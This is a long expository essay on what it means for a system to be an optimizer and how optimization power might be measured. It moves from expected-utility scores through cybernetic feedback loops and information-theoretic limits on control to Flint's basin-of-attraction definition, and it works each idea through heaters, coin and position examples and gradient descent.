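where Eₐ and E₀ are the expected utilities under pₐ and p. The positive number k sets the unit and may depend on p and u, but not on the action. Every such measure is therefore the gain in expected utility, in one unit or another.

The impossibility comes from adding the seventh condition to the six formal ones. The six already conflict in one marginal case, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Repeatedly halving a utility function brings it closer and closer to a constant. The second condition keeps the score unchanged under halving, but the fourth requires a constant utility function to score zero. The theorem has to exclude such agents to have any content.

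According to the post, the theorem is moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure of this kind exists, though some subtle choice of k might still prove useful. Dividing by the baseline standard deviation is one such choice, except where utility doesn't vary under the baseline. But for any choice of k, strict monotonicity forces the measure to rank the actions available in a given situation exactly as expected utility does, so anything new would have to come from comparing different situations or agents.

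One commenter rejected strict monotonicity with an example. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter saw no reason to count the robbery as less optimization, since it is harder to pull off. The reply was that one might want to give credit only for useful optimization. The exchange suggests that "optimization" covers both difficulty and benefit, and that a measure satisfying the fifth condition gives priority to benefit.

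The post favors dropping convex-linearity, following a proposal by Scott Garrabrant. The proposal starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the default, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default distribution to the new one, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A similar term gives negative scores to actions that make things worse. The combined measure satisfies the other five formal conditions.

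Garrabrant's measure does give the coin agent credit for all its precautions, though still none for their side effects. If the agent raises the chance of avoiding heads from 50 to 99 percent, it scores about 2.3 bits. At 99.99 percent it scores about 5.6 bits, and the score grows without limit as the agent approaches certainty. But because the measure isn't convex-linear, it applies only to probability distributions, so an observer can't use it to score a single outcome.

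Altair chooses the other option and keeps the ranking. In his view, utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles, whereas optimization in general only requires a state to move up an ordering. Natural selection generates mutations, and some of the mutants die, without anything weighing gambles against each other. He has also worked only with deterministic systems, in which each state has only one future.

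*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* doubts that this is enough, because most environments of interest are effectively random. A ranking can settle some comparisons between gambles, such as when one is at least as likely as the other to reach every level, but not whether guaranteed second place is better than an even chance of first or third. The post considers using Altair's version of the bits as values and adding them up over time, but then the best optimizer is the agent that maximizes expected reward, and the definition no longer relies on the ranking alone.

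Another problem with using bits as values is that the baseline then determines how far apart the outcomes are. If eight outcomes are equally likely, the second-best scores 2 bits and an even chance of the best or third-best averages 2.21, so the gamble scores higher. If the baseline instead gives the top three outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/2, from best to third-best, the second-best scores 1.68 bits and the gamble averages 1.15. Changing the observer's baseline reverses the result, even though the agent ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases.

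## Is a feedback loop what makes something an optimizer?

The feedback-based definition avoids disputes over baselines. Whether a thermostat's readings change what its heater does next is a fact about the two devices, and an observer can establish it without estimating what the temperature would have been without them.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used feedback to explain purpose. Many scientists then distrusted the idea of purpose, chiefly because it seemed to let a future result cause the actions that lead to it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing the gap between a present state and an intended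 one, as steam-engine governors and thermostats had long done. The paper extended this idea to animals and people, and became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It was about purpose rather than optimization, but Worley's formula is close to its main claim and shares many of its difficulties.

### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behavior by what an observer can see from outside, ignoring how the object works. They call behavior active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses that purpose, not the muscle contractions. A torpedo that seeks its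 target is also purposeful. A roulette wheel isn't, and neither is a clock, because although it is orderly and useful, it doesn't move toward a final condition.

Engineers used "feedback" for both the positive and negative kinds, but the 1943 paper uses it only for negative feedback, in which "signals from the goal" restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. The paper claims that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback.

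Yet the paper then divides purposeful behavior into a kind with feedback and a kind without. For example, a snake strikes at a frog without feedback, because the strike is too fast for anything the snake sees after it starts to change the movement. In *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, Nahas (2025) attributes the apparent contradiction to two meanings of feedback. A signal from the frog triggers the strike, whereas continuing signals from a torpedo's target change the torpedo's course.

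The feedback-based definition of optimization requires a system's own effects to return to it. A person who reads the weather forecast and sets a heater for the night doesn't meet this requirement, because nothing the heater does will change the forecast. She has used feedback only in a looser sense, in which one signal in advance is enough. By the stricter standard, the snake's strike is also open-loop.

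### What the loop does for a room

Suppose a room would settle at d degrees without heating, and a heater raises this by K degrees for every degree that the room is below 20. The number K, called the gain, says how strongly the heater responds to an error. If y is the temperature at which the heated room settles, then

y = d + K(20 − y), and so y = (d + 20K)/(1 + K)

With K = 9, the room settles at 19 degrees on a night when it would settle at 10 without heating. On a colder night, when it would settle at 2 without heating, it reaches 18.2. A heater preset to add 10 degrees brings the room to 20 on the first night and 12 on the second. An 8-degree change in the weather therefore moves the room by 8 degrees with the preset heater and by 0.8 with the feedback loop.

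The preset heater does better on the first night because whoever set it guessed that night's conditions correctly. With the feedback loop, the room never quite reaches 20 degrees on a cold night, because the loop would add no heat at that temperature. The remaining error is (20 − d)/(1 + K), which here is a tenth of the error without heating. Raising K to 99 cuts it to a hundredth, so the room reaches 19.9 degrees on the first night and 19.82 on the second.

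But a higher gain isn't always better. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light and overshoots when the light changes direction. The machine then gets a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots further the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. The room's temperature can swing in the same way if the heater acts on old readings. Suppose the heater takes a reading once an hour and holds its output until the next one, and the room settles fully in between. With K = 9 and d = 10, the balance point is still 19. If the room starts at 19.1, the heater adds 8.1 degrees and the room goes to 18.1. The heater then adds 17.1 degrees, and the room goes to 27.1. Each departure from 19 is nine times the last, in the opposite direction.

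Wiener had asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness produced this pattern. As Nahas recounts, Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum. A patient who tries to drink from a glass swings it more and more widely as it approaches his mouth, and the water spills. On this basis, the 1943 paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

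So a loop built to correct errors can amplify them. According to the paper, poorly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, so whether a loop's feedback is negative or positive depends on its timing as well as its wiring. By Worley's formula alone, the hourly heater is an optimizer even while it drives the room's temperature away from 20 degrees.

### The weighted roulette and the missing pin

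The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that on the paper's definition of behavior, a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. His better-known examples, which Nahas reports, concern goals. One is a roulette wheel that tends to stop in one position because someone has added a weight to it. Another is a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. Both reach a final condition that is correlated with some other object or event, so both have apparently become purposeful.

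Taylor's clock is like the coin whose owner invents a metric after seeing how it landed, because somebody can find an event to match whatever state a thing ends up in. Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock, because nothing would have delayed the breakdown if the clock had been about to break an hour early. The weighted roulette wheel is harder to exclude, because its weight pulls it back toward the same position from either side.

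Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year and accepted the weighted roulette. According to Nahas, they allowed for passive purposeful behavior, including the movement of a compass needle. They also insisted that an observer should be able to recognize purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performed it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls were driving the car instead of a person.

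Whether the car uses a feedback loop may not matter for predicting whether the man will escape. But the example works because the observer can see the car turn after the man when he dodges. On a single night of the weather it was set for, the preset heater warms the room just as a heater with a feedback loop would, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching.

Another problem with the phrase "signals from the goal" is that the goal may not exist, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed in 1959. Nahas finds the same point in what the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry wrote in 1918 about someone hunting for a pin. The hunter isn't looking for any particular pin, and he can keep looking even if there is no pin to find. A pin that doesn't exist can't send signals, so whatever directs the hunt has to be in the hunter.

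For a thermostat, the fix is simple. Its goal is the setting on the dial, not an object at 20 degrees, and the gap between the setting and the reading exists even if the room never gets warm. But an observer can then no longer infer the goal from the result alone. The room in the example settles at 19 degrees on one night and 18.2 on the other, so anyone who takes the resting temperature as the goal will be wrong both times. The observer can work out the setting from the two nights together if he knows what d was and assumes that the heater responds in proportion to the error, but that is already an assumption about the heater's structure.

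Hans Jonas, another philosopher whom Nahas discusses, objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo pursues a target that somebody else chose, and a pilot keeps a plane level for some further end that isn't part of the loop. This objection is serious for a theory of purpose but less damaging to a theory of optimization, because the heater warms the room no matter who turned the dial or why. But it does show that describing a loop with a reference value doesn't explain where the value came from.

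### What counts as a loop

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had mostly attacked the black-box approach and the use of the word "teleological". Like the cyberneticians, they accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. Wimsatt thought it deserved closer examination, and the example of the heated room shows why.

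With the heater off, the room loses heat when it is warmer than d and gains heat when it is colder, at a rate proportional to the difference. This can be written as a correction proportional to an error, with d as the reference value. It has the same form as the thermostat's correction, even though no one installed a device to produce it. Taylor restated negative feedback as the case in which the effects of an object's behavior indirectly act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A parachutist seems to fit this description too. Her fall creates air resistance, which grows with her speed and opposes the fall until she descends at a steady rate. The 1943 definition requires an error relative to a "relatively specific goal", but an observer could call the steady rate the goal, just as he could call d the goal of the unheated room.

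One way to tell these cases apart is by where the energy for the output comes from. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the input in active behavior doesn't directly power the output. A thermostat's sensor passes on a reading, and the electricity supply provides the heat. In the unheated room, the heat itself feeds back. The word "signals" in the feedback-based definition suggests a distinction like this, which would exclude the unheated room and the parachutist.

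It would also exclude some systems that should count. The 1943 paper classes a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. Yet a bird that glides back to its nest through shifting winds corrects its course just as a torpedo does. To include the bird but not the parachutist, one would have to say that the bird's senses carry signals and the air under the parachute doesn't. That is plausible, but the definition would then depend on what counts as a signal, which can't be determined just from the fact that the causes form a loop.

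### More is better, and snow makes snow

Demski's first objection to Worley's formula concerned the sign of the feedback loop. If only negative feedback counts, all optimization becomes a kind of homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady condition. But some optimizers maximize a quantity and would not correct it downward at any level.

Such an optimizer is hard to describe as a negative feedback loop with an unreachable reference value, because in practice the feedback would stop having any effect. If a thermostat were set to 1,000 degrees, the heater would run at its maximum output at any temperature the room could reach, whatever the readings were. A more promising candidate is a program that climbs a hill by following the slope upward and stops where the ground is level. It reduces the slope to zero, which is negative feedback. However, it corrects the slope, while the metric is height,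 so it can stop on top of a minor peak, where the slope is also zero.

Nahas discusses two French critics of cybernetics who had earlier made a similar complaint about living things. Georges Canguilhem held that organisms respond to challenges by setting new norms for themselves, and Gilbert Simondon regarded stability as an organism's means, not its end. One could try to explain these cases by adding a second loop that adjusts the first one's reference value, but one would then have to ask what the second loop is for.

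If positive feedback also counts, far more things fit the definition. Demski's example is a planet with plenty of water. Snow reflects sunlight, so the planet absorbs less heat, gets colder and gathers more snow. Suppose each degree of cooling produces enough snow to cause another half degree of cooling. An initial drop of 1 degree then becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 degrees. If each degree causes at least one more, the cooling continues until something else stops it, such as the planet running out of bare ground for snow to cover.

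Demski wasn't sure whether to call this optimization, but allowed that it might be fine. A good reason not to is that the same loop also works in reverse. If the planet warms slightly, snow melts, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight, and the planet warms further. The loop amplifies the first change in temperature, whether up or down, so no single ranking of temperatures describes what the planet does. A company that invests its profits in making more profit is also a positive feedback loop, but after a bad year its owners try to recover. Since losses may feed on themselves too, the owners give the company its direction rather than the loop.

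### Guessing and checking

Guess-and-check search poses the opposite problem, because it looks like optimization but has no obvious feedback loop. For example, a program might draw candidates at random and keep the best one so far. Demski pointed out that finding an improvement doesn't help the program find another, since each draw is independent of earlier draws.

A defender of the formula could answer that the loop runs through the program's memory. The program compares each new candidate with the best so far, so earlier results affect whether it keeps what it draws. This is correct, but the loop disappears if the program instead draws ten candidates at once, scores them separately, and picks the one with the highest score. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the chance that the best is among ten draws is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 percent, whether the program draws them one after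 another or all together. It would be odd if only one of two equally successful versions were an optimizer.

Demski distinguishes selection, which means evaluating many candidates before choosing, from control, which means acting directly on a world that one can't reset. Feedback is a natural way to describe control. A thermostat can't try out ten nights and keep the best, so it has to correct the temperature as it changes. Selection depends on comparing candidates, and the comparison needn't feed back into anything. In the same discussion, Demski said he suspected the right course was to break "optimization" down into more careful concepts, starting with these two.

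### Goals that nobody observes

A feedback loop also seems to need a target that the system can measure. Demski's counterexample is an agent that steers toward a future with a flourishing galactic civilization. A more modest example is a forester who plants oaks for people who will walk among them in two hundred years. She can check the soil and replace seedlings that die. These are feedback loops, but they correct things other than the result she cares about. If she has misjudged the future climate, she will get no feedback in time to correct the mistake.

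Demski anticipated the reply that the loop may lie inside the agent's head. The forester imagines a planting scheme, predicts how it will turn out, revises it and predicts again, and stops when she can't improve the predicted result. Cybernetics allowed for internal loops. McCulloch, one of its early theorists, described regulatory circuits that lie entirely within the central nervous system. He also described appetitive behavior, such as an animal's pursuit of food, as a feedback loop that runs partly through the organism and partly through its environment.

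The reply works for agents that plan, but it changes what the definition means. A thermostat gets feedback from the room's actual temperature, whereas the forester gets it from her own predictions, so her loop improves the plan by her own estimate. Whether it also improves the forest depends on how accurate those predictions are. With a bad enough model of tree growth, she could refine her plan for years and leave the site worse than if she had planted at random.

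It doesn't work for every agent, though. Demski's imagined agent with a hardwired rule has no loop connecting it to the metric, and no internal loop that represents or predicts the metric. A third heater shows that this is possible on a small scale. Its only sensor is outside the house. It uses the outdoor temperature to calculate what temperature the room would settle at without heating, then adds enough heat to bring the room from there to 20 degrees. It doesn't search through alternatives or predict their results, and its heat doesn't noticeably affect the sensor.

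| Heater | Usual night | Colder night | Usual night, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature without heating | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Preset to add 10 degrees | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Feedback loop with K = 9 | 19 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Outdoor sensor, fixed rule | 20 | 20 | 12 |

On the first two nights, the heater with the outdoor sensor does better than the loop. If the metric is closeness to 20 degrees, an account based on results can't call the loop an optimizer on those nights without calling this heater one too. The loop's advantage appears in the last column, where a window is open. The outdoor sensor can't detect the open window, so the fixed rule adds 10 degrees as usual and the room stays at 12. The loop detects the cold whatever its cause, so it can handle causes its designers never thought of, provided they affect the variable it measures.

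The heater with the outdoor sensor still needs information about the night. How far any controller can get without information is a separate question. Feedback may also have shaped the heater's rule, through years of adjustment by an engineer or, for a learned agent, through training. But that feedback loop would be part of the rule's history. Once the rule is fixed, the heater carries it out the same way whether an engineer refined it over years or guessed it correctly the first time.

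### The rock

A defender of Worley's formula could also point to the loop between an agent and its surroundings. Even a hardwired agent acts on its surroundings, and the changed surroundings affect what it observes and does next. Demski granted this but said the same could be said of a rock. A rock in the sun warms up, gives off more heat as it warms, and settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it gains it. If this is enough for a loop, everything has one, and the definition again counts nearly every object in the world as an optimizer.

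Philosophers had spent decades trying to exclude such cases. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reviews theories on which a system is goal-directed if it returns to some state after disturbances and can reach that state from many directions. The kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 percent meet this test, but so does a marble in a bowl. Ernest Nagel, who defended the approach, admitted that without a further condition the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and so be superfluous.

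The further conditions didn't help much. One proposal required at least two independent forces that restore the state, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two, gravity and magnetism. Another required the system's own structure to maintain the balance, as when a steam engine loses its steady speed if someone dismantles the governor. But the marble also stops returning to the center if someone shatters the bowl. A third required the causes to be complex and indirect, and Bedau answers it with increasingly elaborate pendulums that are no more goal-directed than a simple one. He concludes that goal-directedness also requires value, which the marble lacks because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. This condition would fit optimizers poorly, since a thermostat that heats an abandoned house still steers the temperature, and people worry about powerful systems because the results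 might benefit nobody.

A narrower definition would count only loops in which a signal about the metric itself returns to the system and changes what the system does to improve it. The thermostat meets this definition, and the rock doesn't unless "signal" is stretched to cover heat. But the definition also excludes the heater with the outdoor sensor, the forester, the program that draws ten candidates at once and Demski's hardwired agent. This strict reading describes thermostats and torpedoes well but leaves out much of what people call optimization, whereas the loose reading lets in everything.

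Worley didn't defend either reading. He said he was happy to count all of Demski's cases as optimization. Those cases include an agent without any suitable loop, so he gave up the claim that optimization requires one. He conceded that his definition makes it hard to answer questions such as "is there a lot here?", and thought this suggested there might be a better and more general model of what he meant. He had used feedback loops because they were the closest and most general model he knew. The other half of his formula, that wherever there is a loop there is optimization, holds only if the snow also counts as optimization.

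## How much of an improbable result can feedback account for?

Demski's hardwired agent reaches an improbable future without a suitable feedback loop, so feedback can't be the only source of surprising outcomes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) answers a version of the question of how much feedback can contribute, using a theorem about entropy.

Their model has a single step. A system starts in a state X, which has some probability distribution. A controller takes an action C from a fixed set, and the system ends up in a state X′ that depends on X, on C and possibly on chance. The controller is open-loop if its action is statistically independent of X, and closed-loop otherwise. If H is entropy in bits, the theorem states that

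H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove with the same actions. The last term, H(X) − H(X|C), is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, which is how much learning the action reduces uncertainty about the initial state, on average. Each bit that the controller gathers about the initial state therefore lets it remove at most one bit more than the best open-loop controller could.

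"Closed-loop" is used broadly here. The term includes the heater with the outdoor sensor if the outdoor temperature is part of the state, even though the heater's output never affects its sensor. In a single step, a controller's effects have no time to return to it. Strictly, then, the theorem limits what observation can add. It applies to feedback because a feedback loop can improve on a fixed action only by using what its sensor measures.

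### Four positions

Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four positions, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle, so its entropy is 2 bits. The only actions are to shift it by zero, one, two or three places.

Without a sensor, a controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the four positions are still equally likely after any shift. If a sensor shows whether the system is in the half containing 0 and 1 or the half containing 2 and 3, the controller can leave the system alone in the first case and shift it by two in the second. The system then always ends up at 0 or 1, and one bit of uncertainty remains. If the sensor shows the exact position, the controller can always bring the system to 0.

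If there is also an action that resets the system to position 0 from anywhere, a controller without a sensor can use it every time and remove both bits.

| Available actions | What the controller observes | Entropy removed | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shifts | Which half | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Shifts | Exact position | 2 | 0 + 2 |
| Shifts and reset | Nothing | 2 | 2 + 0 |

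The reset works without information because it sends four different states to the same one, whereas a shift keeps different states distinct. As with Yudkowsky's switch, the difference between the original states must end up elsewhere. Touchette and Lloyd show that any entropy an open-loop controller removes from a system must reappear in the controller and its surroundings.

The theorem limits how much observation can add, but it doesn't show where a particular result came from. Even if a reset is available, a controller might read the exact position and shift the system to 0, using two bits of information for a result the reset could have produced with none.

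### Why the limit holds

A proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, starts from what is left to do once the controller has chosen an action. Consider only the occasions on which it chooses one particular action, c. On those occasions the initial state has its own distribution, which is narrower than the original if the controller has observed something useful. The controller now does the same thing to every state in that distribution, which is just what an open-loop controller does. It therefore can't remove more than ΔH_open:

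H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Knowing which action the controller took can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities and subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem.

The proof works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over all initial distributions, not just the value for the actual one, because an observation can leave a distribution quite different from the original. The 2004 paper states this condition explicitly. To see why it matters, suppose the system with four positions has only two actions. The first moves positions 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 alone. The second moves 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. If all four positions are equally likely, either action removes half a bit when taken without observing the system. A controller that observes which half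 the system is in can always bring it to 0, removing 2 bits with one bit of information. Adding that one bit to the half bit would give a limit of 1.5 bits, which is too low. The maximum ΔH_open is one bit, which the first action removes when the system is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, so the correct limit is 2 bits.

### Wasted information and chaotic systems

Controllers often fall short of the limit. If the controller that knows the system's exact position shifts the system by that number, 0 stays at 0, 1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 0 and 3 goes to 2. The controller has used two bits of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

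A less obvious way to waste information is to correct too strongly for a noisy measurement. Touchette and Lloyd analyze a controller that measures how far a variable is from its target and corrects it by the full amount measured, where both the variable and the measurement errors follow bell curves. If the errors vary as much as the variable does, the sensor supplies half a bit per reading, but the controller doesn't reduce the variable's entropy, because the measurement errors introduce deviations as large as the ones it corrects. Correcting by half the measured amount reduces the entropy by exactly half a bit, which is all the information the sensor supplies.

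Sometimes every available action increases entropy, so ΔH_open is negative and a controller needs information just to keep entropy from rising. The paper's example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). For many values of r the sequence is chaotic, meaning that nearby starting points soon move far apart. The controller can adjust r slightly at each step. In one of the four cases tested, a small interval of possible values grows by about half at every step, so keeping x within an interval of a given width requires a sensor that locates x to within two thirds of that width, or about 0.59 bits of information per step. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controlled interval stayed above the theoretical minimum in all four cases. It was close to the minimum when the sensor rounded its readings and clearly above it when the sensor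 added random noise.

For a controller that acts repeatedly, only new information counts at each step. If a thermostat takes the same reading twice in an unchanged room, the second reading adds no information. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have since found a similar limit for repeated actions, in terms of physical entropy.

### Entropy is not optimization power

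The theorem doesn't settle how much feedback can contribute to optimization, because it concerns the removal of entropy, and entropy doesn't depend on the metric. Optimization power can rise while entropy stays the same. Suppose lower-numbered positions are better, and the system is at position 3 with probability 7/8 and at position 0 with probability 1/8. A controller without a sensor shifts it forward one place, so 3 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. The final distribution has the same entropy as the first, but the baseline probability of ending up at 0 or 1 was 1/8, so the controller scores 3 bits every time. It doesn't need to observe anything because the starting position is fairly predictable. Demski's hardwired agent could work in the same way if its rule suited the world it started in.

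Touchette and Lloyd measured success by entropy but acknowledged that other tasks require other measures, such as distance from a target. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of cost functions.

Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't produce a useful theorem. Some combination of initial state and action yields the largest possible gain in utility, and an open-loop controller can achieve this gain if the system always starts in that state. Because the theorem's open-loop term is the maximum over all initial distributions, it already equals the largest possible gain, and the bound holds trivially without the mutual information.

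### What one bit of observation can unlock

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a system can gain from one bit of observation. He measured optimization by how much control the system has over the outcome. The system is given a random goal and chooses its actions based on that goal and what it observes. The measure is the most bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone, across all possible ways of choosing actions. He conjectured that each bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimization.

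This holds in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a fair coin flip and 1 if it doesn't. Without seeing the coin, the system can't change the outcome's probabilities. If it can see the coin, it can choose either outcome, so one bit of observation adds one bit of control.

Wentworth then accepted a counterexample in which a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that has to guess the password gets through so rarely that it conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that observes the password conveys a million bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) likewise answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many."

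The gain from observing is still limited relative to what the system could do without it. Suppose an n-bit message gets through only if its last digit matches a hidden fair bit, and otherwise arrives as all zeros. A system that sees the hidden bit can convey n − 1 bits, about twice as many as it could without seeing it. Wentworth guessed that a single observed bit could at most roughly double what a system achieves, with a small addition to cover cases like the coin.

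A short argument supports him. A system that can't see a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 can guess the more favorable value and act as if it had seen it. It will be right half the time, and the onlooker's doubt about whether it was right reduces its control by at most one bit. So a system that can achieve B bits of control without the observation can achieve at most 2B + 2 with it. The gain from the observation can be arbitrarily large, but only for a system that already has a great deal of control without it.

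The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Their open-loop term allows for every initial distribution, including one in which the password is always the same, so a controller without a sensor could open the lock every time. The theorem attributes the large effect of opening the lock to the available actions, while Wentworth's measure attributes it to the observation that makes the lock usable. Both approaches seem legitimate, but the theorem is about what the lock can do, and Wentworth's measure is about how much knowing the password helps.

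### Requisite variety and good regulators

W. Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, had stated a simpler limit in the 1950s, his law of requisite variety. If each of a regulator's responses leads to different outcomes for different disturbances, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For example, if a system can start in any of four positions and the regulator has only two shifts to choose from, it can't confine the system to fewer than two positions, however good its sensor.

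In terms of entropy, the outcome's uncertainty is at least the disturbance's minus the response's. This follows from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem when ΔH_open is zero, because an action can't carry more information about the state than it has entropy. Their version is more general, since it allows for resets and other actions that merge states. It is also stricter, because variety is useful only if it carries information about the state. A controller that picks its shifts at random has plenty of variety but no mutual information with the position, so it removes no uncertainty.

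Ashby and Roger Conant's good regulator theorem of 1970 seems to go much further. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a setup in which the regulator receives an input from the system and then takes an action, which together with the system's state determines an output. The theorem shows that if the aim is to minimize the output's entropy, an optimal regulator without unnecessary complexity always takes the same action in a given state of the system.

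"Model" means only this mapping from states to responses. The theorem doesn't show that the regulator contains a representation of the system or predicts anything. If a reset is available, a regulator that always uses it is optimal, and its mapping gives the same response to every state, so this "model" contains no information about the system. The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's limit applies at any level of performance. The original setup doesn't cover a thermostat that responds to the temperature it is changing. The generalization allows the regulator to have imperfect knowledge of its environment, but keeps the aim of minimizing entropy.

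### Measuring the response itself

J Bostock, who also writes on LessWrong, proposed a measure that compares how much a small disturbance affects a later variable when the controller can respond and when its action is held at what it would have been without the disturbance. If the effect is larger when the action is held fixed, the controller was suppressing it.

The heater with a gain of 9 reduces the effect of a change in the weather tenfold, so it scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The preset heater scores zero because its output doesn't change with the weather. A thermostat with the crossed connection increases the weather's effect, so its score is negative.

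This comparison avoids much of the trouble with baselines because it doesn't require a probability distribution over outcomes. But someone has to decide which part is the controller, and the score depends on the disturbance. For example, the heater with the outdoor sensor completely cancels a change in the weather but does nothing about an open window.

A reset always takes the same action, so holding the action fixed changes nothing, and the reset scores zero however improbable its result. The measure therefore counts only what comes from responding to circumstances, and leaves out what a well-chosen fixed action can achieve. Like entropy, it also does not depend on whether the result is good. A thermostat set to 5 degrees suppresses disturbances as well as one set to 20, so it would score the same even though the room would be too cold for the people in it.

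## Is recovery from disturbance a better test than either?

Flint's definition depends on disturbances, as Bostock's measure does, but it doesn't require identifying a controller first. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. One of his examples is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, bricks and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber, the house doesn't get built because no builders remain.

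Mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such a target set an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to theirs. A later review of the essay argues that the words about perturbations add nothing, because a system that is still inside its basin after a perturbation goes to the target by definition. This is right if a "state" includes everything that someone might disturb. But Flint often describes a basin more narrowly, for instance as the places in a valley where a ball might start. A barrier across the slope isn't one of those places, so the basin doesn't determine whether the ball gets past it.

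### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The function is (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x² = 2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the current estimate:

new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates rise slowly toward 1.41421, and the program stops when the slope is almost zero.

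Now suppose someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 10. The slope there is 3,920, so the next estimate is 6.08, the one after that is 5.23, and the program works its way back down to the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using. This one may take a different number of steps, but Flint points out that it ends with exactly the same answer if it has time to converge fully. (With the stopping rule in his code, a run that approaches from above and one that approaches from below differ by about a billionth.)

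Flint overstates the basin by including every number the variable can hold. From −1, the program goes to the negative square root. At 0 the function has a small peak, where the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. If someone overwrites the estimate with 30, the next one is −77.76, and the numbers then grow without limit. Estimates from 0.01 to 15 all lead to the right answer, so the program still meets the definition, but with a much smaller basin. The program also needs time to recover between disturbances. If someone resets the estimate to 1 after every step, it never gets past 1.004.

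### A ball, a valley and a robot

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions, one of which is robustness, meaning how many ways and how far one can perturb a system without changing where it tends to go. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube or builds a barrier below it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the new system recovers from more perturbations. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the ball near one end of the scale and the robot further along.

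The robot also adds new weaknesses, since a cut wire or one flipped bit of memory could disable it. Whether the ball is safer with the robot therefore depends on which disturbances are likely, and counting dimensions isn't enough to tell.

Adding the robot gives the system duality, because it now has an engine and an object. The Dovetail page *Optimizer* suggests a way to find the engine: if two states differ only in one region, and only one state leads to optimization, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. The test picks out the robot, which seems right, but it also picks out the ball, since a cube in the same place wouldn't roll. The test finds necessary parts, and Flint's point about the liver was that a necessary part need not be an optimizer.

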